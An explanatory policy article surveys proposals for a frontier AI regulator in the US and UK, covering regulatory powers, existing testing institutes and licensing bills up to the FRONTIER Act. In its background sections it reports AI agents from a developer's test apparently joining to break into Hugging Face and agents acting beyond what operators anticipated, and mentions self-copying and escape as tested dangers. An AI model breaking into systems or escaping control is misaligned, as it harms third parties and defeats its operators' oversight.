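# Proposals for a dedicated frontier AI regulator with broad rulemaking authority

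## What a frontier AI regulator would do, and what exists now

A frontier AI regulator is a public body with legal authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of these companies have proposed such a body for the United States or the United Kingdom. The proposals range from an agency that would license frontier models to a small office that would collect reports and step in when something goes badly wrong. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament had created one. Both countries have government institutes that test models, but these depend on access the companies give voluntarily.

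### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry or draft a contract. Regulators organised by sector are poorly suited to overseeing such models. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator can examine a credit-scoring system, but neither has authority over the underlying model that other firms use to build both.

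"Most capable of its time" is too vague for a statute, so bills usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Many set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a little under four months of continuous running. Few organisations can afford this, so the threshold excludes universities and most start-ups. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Better training methods can produce more capable models with the same compute, so a threshold that covers the right models one year may miss dangerous ones a few years later.

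Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models could finish reliably became twice as long every five months from late 2024 onwards, and most recent models were well above that trend. Narayan (2026) reported those results to Parliament as minister for AI in *Artificial intelligence update*, along with a run of incidents from the summer.

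The best known of these incidents is the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the models generated some 700 agents, which joined together to break into the platform. Anthropic and AISI reported incidents of their own. Narayan describes a shared pattern in which operators set a task, usually with some rules or details about the environment, left the agent alone for hours or days, and later found that it had acted in ways they had not anticipated. Because the Hugging Face attack grew out of a developer's own test, a regulator that examined models only when they went on sale might never have looked at it.

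### The powers a regulator can hold

A legislature can give a regulator power to demand information, test models, write rules, issue licenses, order corrections, stop a model and impose fines. Most proposals include only some of these powers.

The power to demand information is the mildest, and the others depend on it because officials would otherwise have to rely on what companies choose to tell them. Officials who have this power may still know less than they need. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that companies had been reporting incidents to Brussels as the law requires, yet her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. According to ECO, the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened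 and which took place in Europe.

Testing lets officials run the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account. The legal question is whether a company may refuse testing. Private firms can do some of the work, though perhaps not all of it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

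Rulemaking authority is the power to write binding rules under a statute. A US agency normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect. In the UK, a minister usually makes the regulations, and Parliament can reject them but seldom amends them. A rule applies to every company within its terms, so rulemaking has a wider reach than an order against a single developer.

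Licensing forbids an activity until a public body permits it. If officials can only issue emergency orders, a developer is free to proceed until they find that a model is imminently dangerous and temporarily stop it. Licensing therefore requires the developer to make the case for going ahead, while an emergency order requires officials to make the case for stopping. If officials are slow or understaffed, a model that needs a licence is delayed, but one subject only to emergency orders stays in use.

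An order to correct is milder because the developer must repair a fault, such as a weak safeguard, but can often carry on meanwhile. A power to stop can apply at several points in a model's life. The House of Commons committee on business and science wants a UK regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already running, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Experts advising California's governor recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also want it to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

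The timing of a regulator's order matters most with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. After publication, a regulator can still bind the developer, but it cannot recall the copies that others hold.

Fines also come only after a violation. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expects to earn more than that by releasing first might accept the fine, which is one argument for pairing fines with the power to stop a release.

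### Why a statute delegates, how much, and to whom

Congress and Parliament seldom write all the technical rules for a fast-moving field into statute, because amending a statute can take years and legislators have other business. Instead, they set the aims and limits and delegate the remaining decisions to an agency, a minister or a cabinet. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that a British frontier AI bill delegate the details of thresholds, requirements, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats.

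A statute also needs someone competent to apply it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gives the example of mills in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This seems a sound argument for an expert enforcer, but it doesn't settle whether the same experts should write the rules.

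A drawback of delegation is that unelected officials make decisions that are only partly technical. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit. Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society accepts, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. This division is probably harder to maintain in practice than on paper, because whoever designs the test for a dangerous capability strongly influences what counts as dangerous.

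The proposals differ in how much authority they delegate. In the narrowest designs, the statute sets the compute threshold, the duties and the penalties, and officials receive reports and enforce the law. Somewhat broader designs let officials change the threshold and specify what a safety test must cover. In the broadest, the legislature sets an aim, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, and the regulator decides what companies must do to meet it. A regulator can also have power over individual companies without power to write the rules. For example, a statute could let an official shut down a model in an emergency but give that official no say in what counts as "frontier".

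They differ as well over who should receive the power:

- An independent agency stands outside the ordinary departments, usually under a board or a head with a fixed term, so that the president or a minister has less control over its decisions. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley chose an independent body for their licensing framework of 2023.
- An office in a department answers to a cabinet secretary and can borrow the department's staff and procedures. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would put one in the US Commerce Department.
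- A testing institute already has the technical staff. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into the regulator, while the Tony Blair Institute objects that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.
- A cabinet and its ministries can fill in a short statute by decree, plan or guideline, which is roughly how South Korea and Japan have proceeded.

Any of these can hand part of the work to private firms. California has enacted a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

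### What exists in December 2026

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It grew out of a government taskforce that had started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). AISI evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, before and after release, and publishes research on evaluation methods. It cannot make a company hand over a model. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

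The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI had no legal means of objecting, and giving it one would take legislation. Voluntary access has still achieved a good deal, and the same article credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Ministers have so far looked instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for stronger protections, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents these as matters to explore, with the detail still to come.

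The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that it has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the proposals for a regulator predate the change.

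CAISI also evaluates models without a general power to demand them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draw up a framework through which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

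The European Union has gone further. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026: it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

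### From the licensing proposals to the new Congress

In 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, policymakers in Washington were considering licensing, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework set out a concrete proposal. Over the next two years, governments moved away from binding rules. California's governor vetoed a frontier safety bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Britain's Labour government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and a statutory footing for AISI, but it introduced no bill to provide them. In 2026 members of both US parties again proposed binding rules, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development,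 which Trump dismissed. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, and in Britain the Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The new majorities alone do not make a US regulator likely. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he expects to be very hard at today's level of concern unless the sponsors weaken the rules.

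## The case for a licensing agency

Advocates of a licensing agency make two claims. The first is that some of the harms AI might cause are irreversible, so someone outside the company should examine a model before its release. The second is that legislators cannot list the dangers in advance, so an expert body should write the detailed rules and revise them as the technology changes. The claims usually appear together, but neither depends on the other. Congress could require a licence and set the test for it in the statute, or it could let an agency write binding safety rules without requiring a licence.

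### Why review would come before release

Liability law normally works after an injury. A product hurts someone, the victim sues, and the prospect of paying damages makes other manufacturers careful. This deterrent depends on the company being able to pay. If a model helped a small group make a pathogen that killed a million people, no developer could cover the loss. A company can't lose more than its assets, so a potential judgment of ten times their value gives it no more financial reason for care than one equal to them.

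Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, proposed a licensing scheme in October 2026. Her office argues in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that AI harms can spread too fast for officials to stop them afterwards, and that fines neither repair the damage nor truly deter a repeat. If that is right, it counts against emergency orders as well as lawsuits, because officials who can act only once the danger is visible may act too late.

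*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, sets out the fullest early version of the argument. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper describes three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may discover them late in training or even after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make robust because users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread through theft, open release or replication by other developers. If capabilities are hard to predict, officials need to test the finished model rather than rely on the developer's forecast. That test has to come before release if capabilities also spread, because they are harder to contain afterwards.

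Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted expert processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and some means of making companies comply. Licensing was one such means, which they thought appropriate only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate.

Supporters also argue by analogy. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's plan by comparing AI developers with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, all of which must accept conditions set by the public before they can open, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. The comparison shows that governments commonly license businesses, but it is less helpful in showing how to license AI developers. A drug company asks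 to sell one substance for a named illness, and a trial counts how many patients recover. An AI developer releases a general-purpose model that customers can use however they choose, so there is no single outcome to count. Banking is a closer comparison because supervisors watch the whole institution and do not approve each loan. But bank supervisors know fairly well what makes a bank fail, and they have centuries of failures to learn from.

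### Why an expert body would write the rules

Supporters of broad rulemaking authority argue that any list of dangers in a statute will soon be out of date. The argument has some merit, though the record is mixed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that safety standards should test whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Three years later, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. After Altman's testimony, a legislator could have named the general category of danger, but nobody could have written a useful test for it then, because such a test has to specify the tools, the number of agents, the hours they run and what counts as an escape.

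The argument for delegation seems strongest for test methods and thresholds, weaker for the broad kinds of harm that a law should prevent, and weakest for how much risk is acceptable. Licensing proposals often treat these questions as one, asking for an expert body because testing is technical and then leaving that body to decide how safe a model must be.

A legislature that delegates authority must also define its terms. Commenting on the first Senate licensing plan, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observed that officials need to define safety, responsibility and harm before they can appropriately license firms. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point for cataloguing the harms. An agency could define these terms by rule, but applicants would not know what they had to show until it finished.

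### What the argument needs to be true

In rough terms, review before release is worth having if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that a given model would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it without review, d is the chance that reviewers would notice the danger and prevent the catastrophe, H is the harm that no later measure could repair, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay to models that turn out to be harmless.

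With invented numbers, if p is one in a thousand, d is one half and H is a trillion dollars, the expected benefit is $500 million per model. A few weeks' delay to a popular model might cost more or less than that. If p is one in a hundred thousand, the benefit falls to $5 million, and almost any delay would cost more. Nobody has a good estimate of p, so this calculation can't settle whether to license. But it suggests that many people who disagree about licensing accept the form of the argument and differ by a factor of a hundred on p.

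The value of d matters as much, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do, and users with more time may get it to do more. If capabilities emerge unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues hold, a review on a single day will miss some of them. The premise that makes review seem necessary therefore also makes it less reliable. Advocates can reply that even a modest d is worth a lot when H is enormous, and that a licence can require continued monitoring after release. This reply seems right, but it supports combining review before release with continuing supervision, rather than relying on that review alone.

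The argument also depends on the danger arising at the stage that requires a licence. A licence for release alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Advocates who take such incidents seriously have to support licensing training or internal use too, which would require regulators to intervene earlier and on weaker evidence.

The case for licensing also assumes that the licence would bind anyone who could do the damage, including foreign developers and those who publish model weights, and that the agency would be competent, properly funded and reasonably independent of the companies it licenses. Opponents of licensing doubt most of these assumptions.

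### Altman, Microsoft and the hearing of May 2023

Altman's appearance on 16 May 2023 made licensing a serious proposal in Washington. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he told the subcommittee that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives.

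Even then, the hard part was setting the threshold for needing a licence. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Altman accepted computing power as a possible measure but preferred that lawmakers use capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him to say which capabilities, Altman was reluctant at first, then suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or help create new biological agents. His preference makes sense in principle, since a model's capabilities make it dangerous. But a company has to know whether it needs a licence before it finishes the model, which favours a threshold based on compute.

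Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, wanted the agency to review AI programs both before and after release, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Both men also supported an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 22 May OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a certain level of capability.

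*Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Microsoft published later that month, also called for a new agency. The agency would license highly capable foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. Developers would give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and external experts test a model before release. Microsoft also proposed licences for data centres, so that the most capable models would run only in facilities that met security requirements. Data centres are large and few, so inspectors could find them more easily than a copied model file. A company that already owns many data centres would also find such a licence easier to obtain than a newcomer would.

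OpenAI has since moved away from the proposal. In May 2025 Altman called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" in testimony to senators, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years before. In its June 2026 blueprint, examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks for a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would copy recent state laws and displace the states' own rules. Altman's change of position does not refute the argument for licensing, but it means that nobody can now cite OpenAI's 2023 testimony as evidence that the leading developers would welcome a licence.

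### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, announced a bipartisan framework for a US AI Act. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and the first of its five parts was licensing. The others covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

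The framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It would therefore cover much more than frontier models. A facial recognition system may be small and cheap, and the worry is that the police will arrest the wrong person. That is a serious harm but a different one from a pandemic, so one licence may not suit both kinds of model.

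To obtain a licence, a developer would have to maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. To limit capture by industry, the senators proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. The body would also monitor technical developments and AI's effect on employment, and keep a public database of models where consumers and researchers could look up serious incidents.

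Besides requiring licences, the framework would make companies liable for harms such as breaches of privacy or civil rights, through both enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by the people affected. It would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Because this version added licensing to after-the-fact liability, the senators had to claim only that liability alone was insufficient.

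The outline leaves much open, including the threshold for "sophisticated". Its four conditions describe programmes that a company must have but set no standard that a model must meet, so a developer with well-documented programmes might still qualify even if its model had alarming test results. The senators may have meant the oversight body to set such a standard by rule, but the text never gives it power to write rules. The text also does not specify whether a developer needs a licence before training or only before release, how long the body may take over a decision, whether it may revoke a licence, or how a company could appeal. An outline may reasonably leave these matters for later, but the strength of a licensing system depends on them.

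Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. Two years later, the two senators introduced their bill on evaluating frontier models, and it took a different approach.

### Licensing written out as a statute

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington campaign group that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, offered congressional offices a complete draft bill. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) set out the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented the bill as the counterpart to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had studied AI risks for the State Department.

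The draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four tiers, from low concern to extremely high concern. Most software would fall into the lowest tier and need no permit. Developers of more worrying systems would have to apply for permits before training or deploying them. For products that use a lot of computing power but pose little catastrophic risk, such as self-driving cars or fraud detection, CAIP proposed a short form and a quick exemption.

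The tiers address the complaint that licensing would burden everybody. They also make the tier definitions the most important text in the law. A statutory definition based on compute or benchmark scores would quickly become outdated, so CAIP gave the administration power to revise the tiers by rule and to write the conditions for a permit. This is the claim about expert rulemaking in its full form, since the same officials would decide who needs a permit and what an applicant must prove. These powers could help the law keep up with the technology, but they would also let the agency extend its own reach without going back to Congress, so a reader's view of them will probably depend on how much they trust the agency.

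Hardware monitoring is part of the proposal because a permit system works only if officials know who should apply. A regulator that relied on applications alone would miss companies unwilling to comply. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so a record of who holds them gives inspectors a list of places to visit.

The emergency powers address a different failure, in which a model proves dangerous after reviewers have granted it a permit based on what they knew at the time. The administration could then order a halt without waiting for the ordinary permit procedure. CAIP evidently did not expect review before release to catch every danger, which fits the doubts about d above.

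The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) hoped that congressional offices would borrow whatever parts of its proposal they liked, so it could be useful even if no member supported all of it. CAIP later published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, with a brief explaining its reasoning. Bills introduced in Congress have been more limited. In 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill focused on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with a Senate-confirmed head. CAIP's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems.

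### S. 2938: taking part without having to pass

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Department of Energy, which has experience of classified testing because it runs the laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons. The bill does not create a licence or an independent body.

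The bill covers systems trained using more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the code, the training data, the model weights and detailed information about the architecture and training. Nobody may deploy such a system without complying. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

This requirement resembles a licence because it makes release conditional on participating in a government testing programme, but the system does not have to pass. The programme tests for the likelihood of various adverse incidents and gives the developer a formal report on the risks. No clause lets the Secretary forbid a release because of the results, so as written, the bill would let a developer release a model the morning after receiving a damning report. However, the bill does not define "participate", and the department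 might argue that a developer has not participated until testing is complete. That would let officials delay the release, and a court would have to decide for how long, since the bill sets no timetable for the tests.

The reach of the bill also depends on when each duty begins. "Deploy" means giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody, and it expressly includes open-source release, so the ban on deployment does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The duty to take part starts earlier, because the bill treats anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a covered system as a developer. If the models in the Hugging Face attack exceeded the compute threshold, the department could have demanded information about them beforehand and offered to test them, but the ban on deployment would not have affected what OpenAI did in its own test.

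Some definitions in S. 2938 would be alarming in a licensing law, but the bill mostly uses them to describe what testers should collect data about, so their breadth matters much less. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when the user asked for three. An "adverse AI incident" includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. If a developer had to prove the absence of such incidents to get a licence, no model would ever qualify.

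The senators' bill grants almost no rulemaking power, in sharp contrast to CAIP's proposal. The only binding rule the Secretary may propose is a new definition of an advanced system, and it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which amounts to passing another law. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, its developer would have no duty to take part until Congress acted.

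The bill would instead require the Secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, and to update it at least once a year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and suggest whether the work needs a new office, a new agency or more money. It must also outline ways of monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and could plausibly escape their control) seems likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

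The two senators have thus put off the licensing question, and there is a decent argument for doing so. An agency that had tested several generations of models would be much better placed to set a passing standard than one that had to invent it in advance, which partly answers CSET's point about definitions. The delay would do little harm if a catastrophic model is ten years away, since testing would take only a year or two before Congress chose a permanent system. If such a model is a year away, the programme could study it and report on it but would have no power to stop it.

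In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in their letter they cited swarms of rogue agents breaking into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about existential risks, and other bipartisan AI bills were also attracting attention. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. If S. 2938 has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

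### The National AI Charter Act

Jayapal's framework of 1 October 2026 goes well beyond the others. It would require every AI company, whatever the size of its models, to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. As of late November, nobody had introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Jayapal's proposal combines charters modeled on banking with testing modeled on nuclear regulation. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve companies valued at less than $1 billion, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

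The charter licenses a company, and the framework regulates its products separately. Companies would have to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it. They would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order directly. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. For serious violations, the government could revoke a company's charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares to a corporate death penalty.

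Many of the terms have little to do with dangerous models. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and chartered companies could not operate in search or social media. Boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. The proposal also includes rules on copyrighted works and surveillance data, and a tax whose proceeds would go to the public. States could adopt stricter protections. Jayapal defends this breadth in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), arguing that market structure, surveillance business models and the profit motive drive the harms, so a law that treats each harm separately will miss the cause. Her office adds that separate bills let lobbyists divide the coalition of people the industry has harmed.

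The competition argument rests on different premises from the irreversibility argument. Someone could be convinced that a model might help to build a biological weapon and still see no reason for its developer to leave the search business. Breaking up a large company might improve competition but leave several smaller ones, each able to train a dangerous model. Combining the two causes may attract more supporters, but it also gives every company that dislikes any one of the terms a reason to oppose the whole proposal.

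The $1 billion line also fits poorly with the case for an expert body. A company's valuation measures what investors expect it to earn, so a small firm with a dangerous biology model could fall well below the line. Congress would decide the charters of the companies most likely to build frontier models, while the specialists handled the rest. One can defend this on democratic grounds, since elected representatives would answer for the most consequential decisions, but it gives up the claim that such decisions need technical expertise. Renewals could become partisan too, as happened with the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816. The fight over its renewal ended with Andrew Jackson's veto in 1832.

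Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or specify how its ownership limits would apply to firms organised in different ways. Amazon, headquartered in Jayapal's district, sells cloud computing, offers other firms' models and develops its own. The definition would determine whether Amazon needs a charter and which of these businesses it would have to give up. A broad enough definition would also cover a hospital software firm that had adapted someone else's model.

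The safety standard has a similar problem. Jayapal writes that the system would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help to build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Almost any capable model could facilitate some crime. Legislative drafters would have to specify how likely or severe a harm must be to trigger the ban, and that threshold would determine which models could be sold.

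### Who decides, when, and on what standard

| Proposal | Who decides | When | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A new federal agency | Once work passes a threshold of capability, with power to revoke | Safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | An independent oversight body | Not specified, though testing must precede deployment | The developer maintains four safety programmes |
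| CAIP model bill, April 2024 | A Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Before training and before deployment, for the systems of greater concern | Permit conditions that the administration writes |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | The Energy Department tests, and the developer decides on release | Before deployment, with some duties from the start of training | Participation, with no pass mark |
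| National AI Charter Act framework, October 2026 | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a charter authority for the rest | Before doing business, every ten years, and before each high-risk release | Charter terms, and a demonstration of safety in a government facility |

The proposals differ most visibly over who decides, but their differences over the standard for approval probably matter more. None of them specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before officials refuse permission, or how much evidence of safety a developer must provide. CAIP would leave these questions to the agency's rules, S. 2938 defers them until the Energy Department has reported, and the other three name a goal or a set of procedures. Without such a standard, an agency could approve nearly every application or almost none and still comply with its statute.

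Any licensing law faces a trade-off over when to review a model. Review before training catches the danger earliest, but officials then have only a plan and a compute estimate to examine. If they wait until just before release, they can test a finished model, but the company may already have been running it internally for months. CAIP proposed requiring permission at both stages, which is the most thorough approach but also demands the most from the agency.

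## The case for a smaller office with limited rulemaking power

Some people accept that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe but do not want an agency that must approve each model. They would have Congress write the main duties into a statute and leave a specific list of details to an office in the Commerce Department. Private verifiers would check the largest developers, and the government would stop a model only in an emergency.

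The most detailed version of this design is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had released a much longer discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in early June. The bill updates the draft's Commerce provisions after seven weeks of comments, according to a release from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases.

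### Why supporters would rather not license

A licence delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, while an emergency power delays only those that officials decide to stop. The earlier condition for licensing, p × d × H > C, assumed that without a review nobody would step in before the harm. If officials can step in later, call e the chance that they notice the danger and stop it in time. A licence then justifies its extra cost only if

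p × (d − e) × H > C

In the first set of invented figures above, reviewers prevent half of the catastrophes. If emergency orders would prevent three in ten, a licence adds $200 million of expected benefit per model rather than $500 million. If they would prevent none, because the harm follows within hours of the first sign, the licence still adds the full $500 million. Supporters of a small office therefore have to believe that e is not far below d. That depends on how early officials learn of trouble, and much of the FRONTIER Act consists of duties to inform them.

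The sponsors' arguments are mostly about burden and speed. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praises the bill for covering only a handful of companies and sparing start-ups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect, but wants something that can pass in this Congress. His argument implies that a stronger law might be better, but it is still a serious one, because even a modest law protects people more than a strict bill that never passes. However, Congress may pass the modest law and then consider the matter closed.

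### Three tiers and two invented companies

The lowest tier covers every frontier developer, meaning any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. (The bill on Trahan's website misprints the figure as "10✖26", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from her office gives it correctly.) The two higher tiers depend on money, counted across the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

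| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | A public report with each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

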